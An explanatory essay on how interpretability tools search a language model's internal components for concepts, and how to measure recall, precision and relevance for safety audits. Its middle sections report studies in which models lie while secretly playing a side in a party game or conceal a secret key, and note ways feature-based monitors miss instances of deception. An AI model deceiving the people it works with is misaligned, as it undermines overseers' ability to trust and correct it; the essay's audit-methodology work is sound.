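# Measuring the recall and precision of concept search over a model's internal components

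## How concept search over model internals works, and where it can miss

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and predicts the next word. Concept search is a family of methods for finding the parts of that network related to a given topic. The user enters a query, such as "deception", and the tool returns a list of internal units that seem to match. A component is any unit that such a tool can search. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside models), offers search over about 50 million components.

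Safety auditors use these tools to look for dangerous knowledge or hidden objectives, but a list of hits doesn't show what the search missed. If a query for "deception" returns twelve convincing components, the model may contain twelve relevant ones or two hundred. Estimating how many were missed first requires knowing what each tool compares, because different search methods miss components for different reasons.

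### Neurons, features and labels

A language model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The simplest component is a neuron, whose output is one of those numbers. To find out what a neuron does, a researcher can collect the texts on which its output is highest and look for what they share. Often they share nothing obvious. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an older vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, also given in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), is that a model often needs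 to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active items from a very large set. Each item is a feature, and the full set is the SAE's dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For a list of activations x, such an SAE computes

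x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i fires on this input. That strength is a weighted sum of the activations with a floor at zero: fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ). Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of firing, and the penalty makes the result sparse. The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, but fewer than 300 fired on an average token.

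The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries failed to capture up to 35 per cent of it. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

Feature 31164353 of the largest dictionary is an example of a good feature. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones include similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It fires on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Not every concept has a feature that matches it this closely. *Position* (2025), a paper on the proper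 uses of SAEs, distinguishes a concept, which is a characteristic that an input may or may not have, from an interpretable feature, whose values follow the presence or absence of a single concept.

Neurons are still worth searching. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a model's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately, are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Neuronpedia now hosts 8.6 million of these neurons alongside its features.

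No one can read millions of components, so a language model usually labels each one with a short description of what the component responds to. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded feature activations over ten million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token snippets with the firing tokens marked and asked for a description. One feature fired in phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and was labelled as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. The label depends heavily on which snippets the model sees. Snippets with the strongest activations give a specific label that fits those cases and leaves out the rest, while an even sample across all activation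 strengths can give a label too broad to be useful.

### Splitting and absorption

SAE training also spreads concepts over components in ways that a searcher would not guess from the query. The milder case is feature splitting, where one concept splits into several narrower features. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate features for words that start with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Splitting does little harm to a searcher who expects it, since each narrower feature is still recognizable as part of the concept.

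Feature absorption is a worse problem. A general feature does not fire on inputs where a more specialised feature fires, and the specialised feature takes over its job. Chanin and colleagues studied feature 6510, which fires on tokens starting with "S" but not on the token "short". Feature 1085 fires there instead. It responds to variants of the word "short" and also carries a component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off feature 1085 badly hurt the model's ability to spell the first letter, but this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "S" direction from the feature. Feature 1085 is therefore relevant to the query "starts with S", though neither its label nor its top examples would show this.

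The sparsity penalty causes feature absorption. "Short" always starts with "S", so an SAE with a separate feature for each would have to fire both. Building the "S" direction into the "short" feature gives the same reconstruction with only one active feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy setting with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second occurred only together with the first, the feature for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

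### Four kinds of search

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes labelling, which goes from a feature to a concept, from search, which goes from a concept to a feature. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, describe current practice as a mix of inspecting top examples, browsing by hand and semantic search.

The most convenient search compares the query with the labels. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The tool embeds every label once, embeds the query when it arrives, and returns the components whose labels are closest. Neuronpedia's "Search Explanations" works this way. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a tool that starts from a similar query but then lets the user check whether each candidate responds to the concept in actual inputs, and how boosting it changes the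 output. Searching by label uses only descriptions of the components, not the model itself, so it cannot find a component that has no label. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 1.3 million community explanations together with the 8.6 million neurons, so the explanations can cover at most about 15 per cent of the neurons.

SemanticLens, a method from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, skips the written label. It works mainly on image models, and goes as follows:

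1. For each component k, collect the images that activate it most strongly (about 30 are enough in their experiments) and crop away the parts that contribute almost nothing.
2. Embed each cropped image with a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in one common space.
3. Average the embeddings. The result, vₖ, stands for the component.
4. Embed the query as q, and compare it with every vₖ by cosine similarity.

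Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, s(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores length. The score of a component is then

score(k) = s(q, vₖ) − s(n, vₖ)

where n is a "null" embedding that stands for background, for example the embedding of a caption template with no object filled in. Suppose component A has a similarity of 0.30 to the query and 0.25 to the null, and component B has 0.27 and 0.15. A would win on raw similarity, but only because its examples resemble captions in general. After the subtraction B leads, by 0.12 to 0.05. Dreyer and colleagues write the search as a maximum, which returns the single best component, though the same score will rank all of them. Averaging has a cost for polysemantic components. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts gets a vector somewhere between cats and cars, close to neither query. *NeuronScope*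 (2026) reports a related failure in written labels, where a single pass over a neuron's examples struggles to capture several distinct meanings, and responds by clustering the examples before describing them.

A third approach runs the model and the SAE on a text that involves the concept, supplied by the user, and ranks features by how strongly they fire. Neuronpedia lets the user sort by the summed activation on chosen tokens and restrict the search to chosen layers. An example in its documentation uses a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations* and sorts features by their activation on the words of the title. The first result is a feature that activates on "Great". Templeton and colleagues likewise found that the top features on a prompt often reflect syntax, punctuation or particular words, so they used sets of prompts and kept only the features that fired on all of them and on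 none of a contrasting set. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, they removed generic image features by excluding every feature that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift.

Search filters can hide the feature a user is looking for. Neuronpedia has a slider that hides features that fire too often. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, had to loosen it to find a general feature for words starting with "z", because a general feature fires on more text than a narrow one, such as a feature for "zebra".

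How strongly a feature activates is also a poor indicator of how much it affects the output. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Three of the five features whose removal most affected the answer "Sacramento" were for the Los Angeles Lakers, California and Los Angeles area codes, and they ranked 70th, 97th and 162nd by activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential. When the researchers ranked features by attribution, a quick estimate of each feature's effect on the output, eight of the top ten were among the ten most influential. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and attribution turned up less useful features on other prompts, but the example shows that a user who reads only the first twenty results ranked by activation can miss most of the influential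 features.

A more systematic version of the same idea uses labelled examples. The user gathers inputs with and without the concept, records which features fire on each, and selects the features that best distinguish the two groups. Templeton and colleagues did this once, with a simple classifier trained on secure and vulnerable code, and found a feature for unsafe code. Baker works with an image generator. A segmentation model marks the part of each picture that shows the concept, and each feature's score is its share of all activation on the concept's regions minus its share on the regions of other concepts. The method then keeps the smallest number of top-scoring features, at most 64, that lets a classifier reach 95 per cent of the accuracy it has with every feature. This is sensible for editing pictures efficiently, but it is a bad way to make an inventory, because once the classifier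 is good enough, the method drops all lower-ranked features, including relevant ones.

### Five places to lose a concept

Between a concept and an auditor who finds it lie five conditions, and each can fail separately.

1. *The model represents the concept.* If it does not, an empty result is correct. Behaviour can sometimes settle this independently of any search: Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked, so it must represent them somehow.
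2. *The dictionary has a component for it.* Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts fare worst. By their estimate, a concept that turns up once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features before it gets one of its own. Until then the model's information about it may sit in a combination of broader features, much as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.
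3. *The component is described correctly.* Labels from top examples miss part of a feature's range, and absorbed concepts leave no trace in them. Some features make sense only by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text it fires on.
4. *The search ranks it high enough.* The Lakers feature was in the dictionary and had an accurate description, and it was still in 70th place.
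5. *The auditor recognises it.* Someone who looks for the reasons behind "Sacramento" and sees a feature for telephone area codes could easily skip it.

A test of the search tool alone measures only how well the tool finds relevant features that are already in the dictionary. If the tool returns 95 per cent of those features, but the dictionary has features for only 60 per cent of the concepts in question, the auditor reaches 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 per cent of the concepts, assuming everything else is perfect. A better ranking algorithm can add at most three percentage points.

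In practice, failures at different stages are hard to tell apart, as with the borough figure. To check whether a dictionary covered a family of concepts, Templeton and colleagues ran a prompt for each one, took the five most active features, had a model label them, and asked a person whether any label specifically indicated the concept. This procedure would count a feature as missing if it ranked sixth or had a vague label. If they checked the boroughs in the same way, ranking or labelling failures may account for part of the missing 40 per cent, and the dictionary may cover somewhat more boroughs than the figure suggests.

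The kind of search also affects where losses occur. A label search depends on the third stage. A prompt search can rank components without labels, but the auditor usually reads labels to interpret the results, so a bad label still causes losses at the fifth stage.

### Recall, precision and rank

Four measures from document retrieval describe how well a search performed. Suppose an invented dictionary has five features related to deception: lies in dialogue, financial fraud, bluffing at cards, people who hide their intentions, and AI systems that pretend to be good. A search for "deception" returns its eight best matches. Lies rank second, fraud third and bluffing seventh, and the other five results are irrelevant. The feature for hidden intentions ranks 40th and the one for AI systems 700th, so the search returns neither.

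| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | relevant components returned ÷ all relevant components | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Precision | relevant components returned ÷ all components returned | 3/8 ≈ 0.38 |
| Recall within the top 3 | relevant components in the first 3 places ÷ all relevant components | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Recall within the top 50 | relevant components in the first 50 places ÷ all relevant components | 4/5 = 0.80 |
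| Reciprocal rank | 1 ÷ place of the first relevant component | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The missed-feature rate is one minus recall, here 0.40. Precision is easy to measure because someone only has to judge the eight results. Measuring recall also requires the total number of relevant components, here five, which nobody can know without judging the rest of the dictionary or finding a way to avoid doing so. Recall within the top k also has a ceiling when k is small. With five relevant components and k = 3, even a perfect search would score 0.60. Reciprocal rank depends only on the first hit, so it would still be 0.50 if the search had missed the other four relevant components.

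### What the auditor needs

Which of these metrics matters depends on the task. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective may need only one strong lead to follow up with other methods. Reciprocal rank suits that case, provided that "relevant" means the component that would expose the objective. If that is the component for AI systems that pretend to be good, the reciprocal rank in the example is 1/700. The 0.50 in the table came from a component for lies in dialogue, which any model trained on novels will represent. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about their own safety-related features, that a model can represent lies without telling them.

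A monitor that should raise an alarm whenever the concept occurs needs high coverage, which is the share of inputs involving the concept on which at least one returned feature fires. If 200 passages involve deception and at least one of the three returned features fires on 150 of them, coverage is 75 per cent, whatever the recall over components. Coverage can be higher or lower than that recall. A search that misses one of the eleven San Francisco features loses almost no coverage if that feature hardly ever fires. A search that returns only the lowercase "l" feature has found one component of two but misses every capitalised word.

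Absorption is most harmful here because a feature can look right on every example a person checks and still miss other instances of the concept. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features in sparser dictionaries tend to have high precision and low recall over inputs, and they warn against relying on such features to track things like deceptive behaviour. Testing can detect these misses. Lin tested a "z" feature from a newer type of SAE, meant to reduce absorption, on 427 words starting with "z" from a Scrabble list, and it fired on every one. The result is encouraging, but the test depended on having a list of the concept's instances, and no such list exists for deception.

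The most demanding use of concept search is finding every related component, which an auditor needs to do to remove a piece of dangerous knowledge or to state that a model lacks it. Recall over components then matters most, and low precision is tolerable as long as people have time to weed out the false hits. Baker's procedure for removing a concept from an image generator guards against an incomplete list. After suppressing the selected features, Baker tests for the concept with a classifier on the raw activations, which can detect the concept through features that the search did not select. This test covers only one layer, and later layers can restore the concept, so Baker also checks the finished images.

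## Deciding which components are relevant to a query

The deception example above assumed that five features were relevant. In a real dictionary, someone has to decide whether each component is relevant, and both recall and precision depend on that decision. A component can be relevant because its label matches the query, because it fires on inputs that contain the concept, or because changing it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers have used all three definitions, which often pick out different components.

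### Three tests of relevance

The label test takes the least work. A judge reads the component's description and decides whether it matches the query, which takes a few seconds and doesn't require access to the model.

The firing test requires running the model, but it doesn't use the component's label. The judge collects texts with and without the concept and checks whether the component fires only on the texts that contain it. The test is weak if the two sets of texts are too easy to tell apart. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, makes the texts without the concept harder by asking a language model for words with several senses and then for passages that use a sense unrelated to the concept. For example, a component for river banks should not fire on a passage about savings banks.

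The effect test changes the component while the model is running. A researcher can raise its activation (steering) or set it to zero (ablation) and see what the model writes. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) defines deception features this way. The model had a secret key, and an answer counted as deceptive if the model did not reveal it. The researchers raised or lowered a feature by five times its original activation and recorded it as a deception feature if the outcome flipped, which gave them 112 features. Some of these may have little to do with deception, because a change that large can also flip an answer by disrupting how the model processes the prompt.

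Many features respond to one thing and promote another. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both for 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 vocabulary tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list, and the output score measures how much raising the feature shifts the model's next-word prediction towards the list. Most features scored near zero on at least one of the two. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When they steered strongly with it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces fluent sentences about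 hair.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same split with written descriptions. Among features whose input and output could both be described reliably, 70.7 per cent had input and output descriptions that were not equivalent. The paper's running example is a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". It passes the firing test for a query about cats and the effect test for a query about affection.

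### The tests applied to deception

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared components' labels, firing and effects for deception. They gave language models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads the Fascist side and the other players demand to know its allegiance. The model would probably lose the game if it told the truth. All 38 models lied at least once.

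In a Gemma 2 dictionary, most features with labels about deception were inactive during most of the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, the model went on lying when more than 100 deception-related features were turned down or up. Turning down a banana feature with the same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

| Feature | Label matches "deception" | Fires while the model lies | Steering stops the lie |
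|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "deception and betrayal" | yes | mostly not | not reported |
| Gemma, "secrecy in interactions" | loosely | reliably | not reported |
| Llama, "tactical deception and misdirection methods" | yes | not reported | no |

The study is preliminary. Some models played only two games, and the firing and steering results come from different models, so no single feature has a result in every column. The features that did not fire may also have accurate labels. A feature for stories about betrayal would not be expected to fire when a model says "I am a Liberal", because only the context makes that sentence a lie. A model can represent lies without telling any, and the query "deception" covers both representing lies and telling them.

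A feature's firing and its effect can also differ, as they did for the features behind "Sacramento". Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that firing patterns do not in general determine an intervention's effect. Ordinary text moves a model's activations in only some directions, so two models could behave identically on all of that text and still respond differently when an intervention pushes their activations in another direction.

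Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which Gemma 2 9B gives the continuation "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. When they switched off the feature that ranked first on firing evidence, the probability barely changed. Switching off the feature in 23rd place raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but attribution was also much more accurate in general. When they switched off single features, it predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, against 17 to 35 per cent for an estimate from firing patterns. Attribution takes one backward pass through the model per prompt, which is little enough compute to give a judge evidence about the effects of many components.

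In the effect test, part of a feature's measured effect may come from other features with similar directions. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering a feature whose direction lies close to many others also pushes along those neighbours. If the neighbours share the target behaviour, changing whether the model refuses a request takes a much smaller push than it does with an isolated feature. Results also depend on the details of the set-up. SAE features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.14 out of 2 for steering in AxBench, and 0.39 when Arad and colleagues reran the test without any filtering.

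### Why a judge should not read the labels

Suppose a dictionary has 100 components that are relevant to a query, but only 60 of them have labels that match it. Another 20 components have matching labels but are irrelevant. A label search returns all 80. A judge who decides relevance by reading the same labels will count all 80 as relevant and find none missing, so measured recall and precision are both 100 per cent. The true figures are 60 per cent recall (60 of 100) and 75 per cent precision (60 of 80).

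When the judge decides relevance from the same labels the search uses, the measurement doesn't detect labelling errors. A relevant component with a wrong label never reaches the list of relevant components, so the search loses no recall for missing it. This also makes comparisons between tools unfair, because a search that finds such a component by running the model loses precision for returning an "irrelevant" result.

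Benchmarks that take their concepts from feature labels have a milder form of this problem, because they favour the feature that supplied the label. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested ten such concepts from AxBench, each on the feature whose label defined it. Even with this advantage, the features scored 0.02 on steering, because they almost never produced text that was both coherent and about the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of simple classifiers whose labels are unknown. This is a good starting point for a judge too, because any proposed label is then a guess that needs evidence.

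### How often labels fail

Labels are usually checked with detection scoring. A language model is given the label and a set of texts, predicts which texts make the feature fire, and is scored on how often it is right. In a variant called fuzzing, tokens in the texts are highlighted, and the model predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. Delphi, the labelling library from the research group EleutherAI, uses both methods.

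Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels by hand for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 dictionary. They wanted each label to cover most of the feature's activity, to be short, to hold up on edge cases, to have clear limits and to mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen labels failed, or 38 per cent. With a sample this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 52 per cent. The failures were of four types:

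| Failure | Labels | Likely effect on a label search |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | missed features or false hits |
| Describes the input when the feature is really about the output | 7 | a query about the behaviour misses the feature |
| Factually wrong | 2 | missed features and false hits |
| Unclear or far too long | 3 | may still match, but is hard to read |

One wrong label described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it fires on tokens that end in "u". One overlong label took 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, where 14 were enough. About 15 per cent of the features examined were mainly about output, and every automatic method tested reportedly gets these wrong.

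Human experts also wrote labels, using prompt tests and steering as well as top examples. On the 27 features with scores for every method, the experts' labels did much worse than the automatic ones, averaging 67.6 per cent overall against 83.8 for Delphi and 81.6 for an AI agent that could run its own experiments. On detection alone, the experts' labels scored 58.0 per cent, Delphi's 85.1 and the agent's 80.9.

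Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring is at fault, and their examples support this. One feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". The expert's label, which described all of this, scored 59 per cent, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5. The expert's label covers more of what the feature does, but a model makes more mistakes when using it as a rule. For another feature, the expert identified the next word the feature predicts and scored 55 per cent, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both wrote and scored the automatic labels, which may have raised their scores. However, Parkhamchuk and Payne themselves chose the criteria by which they judge the experts' labels to be better. At the least, a high detection score does not show that a label is complete enough to decide relevance.

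Single scores hide such problems, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores, each from 0 to 1, to measure how well a label fits a feature. Its results for Neuronpedia's labels cover 1,000 random features from each of two Gemma 2 dictionaries.

| Measure | What it tests | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | texts written from the label fire the feature more than random texts do | 0.43 | 0.29 |
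| Responsiveness | natural texts with the concept fire it more than texts without | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Purity | strong firing occurs only on the concept | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness | changing the feature puts more of the concept into the output | 0.17 | 0.13 |

A clarity of 0.43 means that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text roughly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a useless label. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt", and sentences about belts don't activate it. Better labelling alone raised clarity on the smaller dictionary to 0.57, so at least part of the shortfall came from the labels. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also found that labels tend to be too broad. They detect this by testing labels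 on sentences that closely resemble the activating examples but don't activate the feature.

### When many features share a label

A label can describe a feature accurately without identifying it, because other features may have the same label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (May 2026), McCann reanalysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had annotated by hand for an earlier study. The 722 features had only 235 distinct labels. Of these features, 82.1 per cent shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". McCann's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, do not add up to 722, even allowing for the one duplicate that the paper mentions.

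McCann expresses the resulting ambiguity in bits. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50 bits, meaning nine or ten yes-or-no questions. A label that belongs to a single feature answers them all. A label on n features leaves log₂ n bits open, so "plural nouns" leaves 6.7. Averaged over all features,

bits left open = Σ (n/722) · log₂ n, summed over the distinct labels,

which comes to 2.85. After reading a label, one is on average as uncertain as if choosing among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

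Detection scoring cannot reveal this. If two features fire on the same texts and have the same label, they get the same score, however high. McCann proposes discrimination scoring instead, which works as follows:

1. For a feature f, find the k other features that fire on the most similar sets of texts.
2. For each such neighbour g, draw pairs of texts: t⁺, on which f fires and g doesn't, and t⁻, on which g fires and f doesn't.
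3. Show f's label to a language model and ask how likely f is to fire on each text.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher probability.

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. Suppose f fires on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in other scientific writing, two contexts that the original annotators mention in their notes. The label "plural nouns" fits both features, so it needs "in algebra" added to distinguish f from g. With eight neighbours and four pairs each, the method takes about 32 times as much compute as detection scoring. McCann has not yet run it on a dictionary, and it may unfairly penalise labels for true duplicates, since no label could distinguish two features that fire on almost the same texts.

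The figure of 82.1 per cent should not be applied to dictionaries in general, because the corpus was not a random sample of features. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, and they cover 326 of the 722 features. Researchers who annotate that many features on one theme will reuse labels. McCann also pools two models and many layers, but a search tool normally shows which model and layer a hit comes from, which would resolve some of the 2.85 bits. On the other hand, McCann counts only identically worded labels as the same, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" count as different. McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often, but has not measured this.

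Shared labels also do not necessarily lower recall. A search for "plural nouns" gives all 101 features the same similarity to the query, so a tool that returns everything above a threshold finds them all. If the tool shows only the top 20, the order among the 101 is arbitrary and recall is at most 20 per cent. But even with full recall, the auditor cannot tell from the labels which of the 101 hits matter. Relevance judges therefore have another reason to look at what each component does.

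### Features that miss part of their concept

Absorption is one way a feature can miss instances of its concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure such misses regardless of cause and without using a label. They collect 15 texts on which a feature fires, ask a language model to write ten similar ones, and run the new texts through the SAE. Sensitivity is the share of new texts on which the feature fires.

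Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on automatic interpretability in a Gemma 2 dictionary with a million features, 82 (6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2 per cent) had 0.2 or less. These shares are modest, but they include features whose firing examples and label would both look fine to a judge. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million.

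To check whether low sensitivity simply meant that the new texts were poor imitations, human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to fire a feature with its real firing examples, without knowing which were which. They judged 79 per cent of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine firing texts mixed in as a control, so the misses seem real. However, the averages exclude 79 per cent of the million-feature dictionary, because Tian and colleagues required each feature to have at least 15 firing texts in two million tokens and to keep firing on shortened snippets. The averages therefore don't cover rare features, which may include many of those an auditor cares about.

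A feature with low sensitivity is still relevant to its concept and should count as a correct search result. But if an auditor wants to use the feature as a monitor, the judge should record its sensitivity along with the relevance verdict.

### Judging from examples

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell texts that make it fire from texts that don't, even if no one can describe the difference. In their test, a judge sees five short texts with highlighted tokens. Four make the feature fire at about the same strength, and the fifth, the intruder, makes other features fire but not this one. A judge guessing at random would pick the intruder 20 per cent of the time.

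In a test on 105 features from a small language model, people answered correctly 64 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when the examples came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores across features. The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, so people with less practice might do worse.

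The intruder test shows whether a feature has a recognizable pattern, but not whether that pattern is relevant to a query. It also shows that judges can work directly from examples, without a label. A relevance judge can look at the same kind of examples alongside the query. If the examples have no recognizable pattern, the judge has good reason to mark the component as unclear instead of guessing.

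### How far human judges agree

In document retrieval, human judges have long disagreed about which documents are relevant to a query. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes the first attempt to test a retrieval system, which Gull reported in 1956. Two teams indexed the same 15,000 documents, ran the same 98 requests and judged the results. They disagreed so much about which documents were relevant that they met to reconcile their lists. Even then they agreed on only 30.9 per cent, and they never compared the two systems.

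Later studies found similar figures. The overlap between two sets of judgments (the items both call relevant, as a share of the items either calls relevant) is usually around 30 per cent. Experts under controlled conditions can reach 80 per cent or more, and they are stricter than non-experts. The overlap shrinks with each added judge. According to Saracevic, the field concluded that a test should use only one judge per query.

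Relevance judgments can be used to compare systems even when judges disagree. In 1968, Lesk and Salton found only 30 per cent agreement between two sets of judges, yet three retrieval methods ranked in the same order whichever set they used. But a safety auditor wants to estimate what share of the relevant components the search found, and that estimate does change with the judge. With only one judge, the auditor can't see how much it would change.

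Agreement between relevance judgments does not prove that they are correct. In a 1964 study by Resnick and Savage, people judged the same reports twice, a month apart. They repeated their verdicts 54 per cent of the time when they had the full text and 70 per cent when they had only the citation. Two judges who read only the components' labels might agree very well and both be wrong.

### Language models as judges

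No team of experts can judge thousands of components for every query, so a language model will probably make many of the judgments. Most of the evidence on how well models judge relevance comes from document search. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), larger models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on whether a document is relevant. On graded scales, only the largest commercial models reach that level. Models are also more lenient than people, and their verdicts agree poorly with human verdicts on the best search systems, the ones a tester most needs to tell apart.

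*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how leniently four open models with three to eight billion parameters judge relevance. On a yes-or-no scale, the models rated a passage higher than the human assessor did in 19 to 45 per cent of cases and lower in 2 to 11 per cent. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.16 to 0.42 on the yes-or-no scale and 0.09 to 0.24 on a four-grade scale. These models are small and now dated, so stronger ones probably do better.

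Some of the errors follow a pattern. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning lowered its rating, and lengthening an irrelevant one tended to raise it. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models overrate passages stuffed with words from the query. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) cites previous studies showing that model judges prefer results from search systems built on language models, and documents with more recent dates. The preference for model-built search could matter a great deal here, because if one language model writes the labels, another ranks them and a third judges the results, all three may interpret "deception" the same way, which would bring back the circularity in a weaker form.

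In Yu and colleagues' tests, models' confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. On the yes-or-no scale, every model averaged over 95 per cent confidence on both its correct and its incorrect verdicts. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a natural way to divide the work, in which the model decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. With this division, people would also need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

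Language models seem more reliable when they judge features from examples. The correlation of 0.83 in the intruder test is one piece of evidence. For another, Liu and colleagues had two researchers independently rate descriptions of 40 features without seeing the automatic scores. A language model's pass-or-fail verdicts matched one researcher's in 95.0 per cent of cases and the other's in 92.5 per cent. Their judgements are still less reliable for middle grades. When Puri and colleagues asked models whether a text expressed a concept, GPT-4o mini matched the larger GPT-4o on 93 per cent of texts that GPT-4o had rated "not expressed" and 79 per cent of those rated "clearly expressed", but only 45 per cent of those rated "partially expressed".

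### A judging protocol

These findings suggest a procedure for judging components. It assumes that someone has already chosen which ones to judge.

1. Write down the query together with the purpose of the audit. "Deception" is too vague. A usable version would be: "Find components that respond when the model states something that its own context shows to be false. The audit is looking for a hidden objective." The query should also say which of the three tests decides relevance. For a hidden objective, that would be firing during the behaviour or an effect on it.

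2. Use three grades and define each with an example. Grade 2 is for components that meet the stated purpose, grade 1 for those that only share its topic, and grade 0 for the rest. Under the query above, Gemma's "deception and betrayal" feature would get a 1. "Secrecy in interactions" could get a 2, but only if it stays silent when a model in the same game tells the truth, since every transcript of that game involves secret roles. Recall can then count grade 2 alone, or grades 1 and 2 together.

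3. Give judges evidence from the whole range of activations. The strongest examples usually look clean, but Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the weaker, noisier ones make up more than 98 per cent of a feature's activity. Two texts from each tenth of the range make a sheet of twenty. Add a few similar texts on which the component is silent, and the measured effect of raising it and switching it off.

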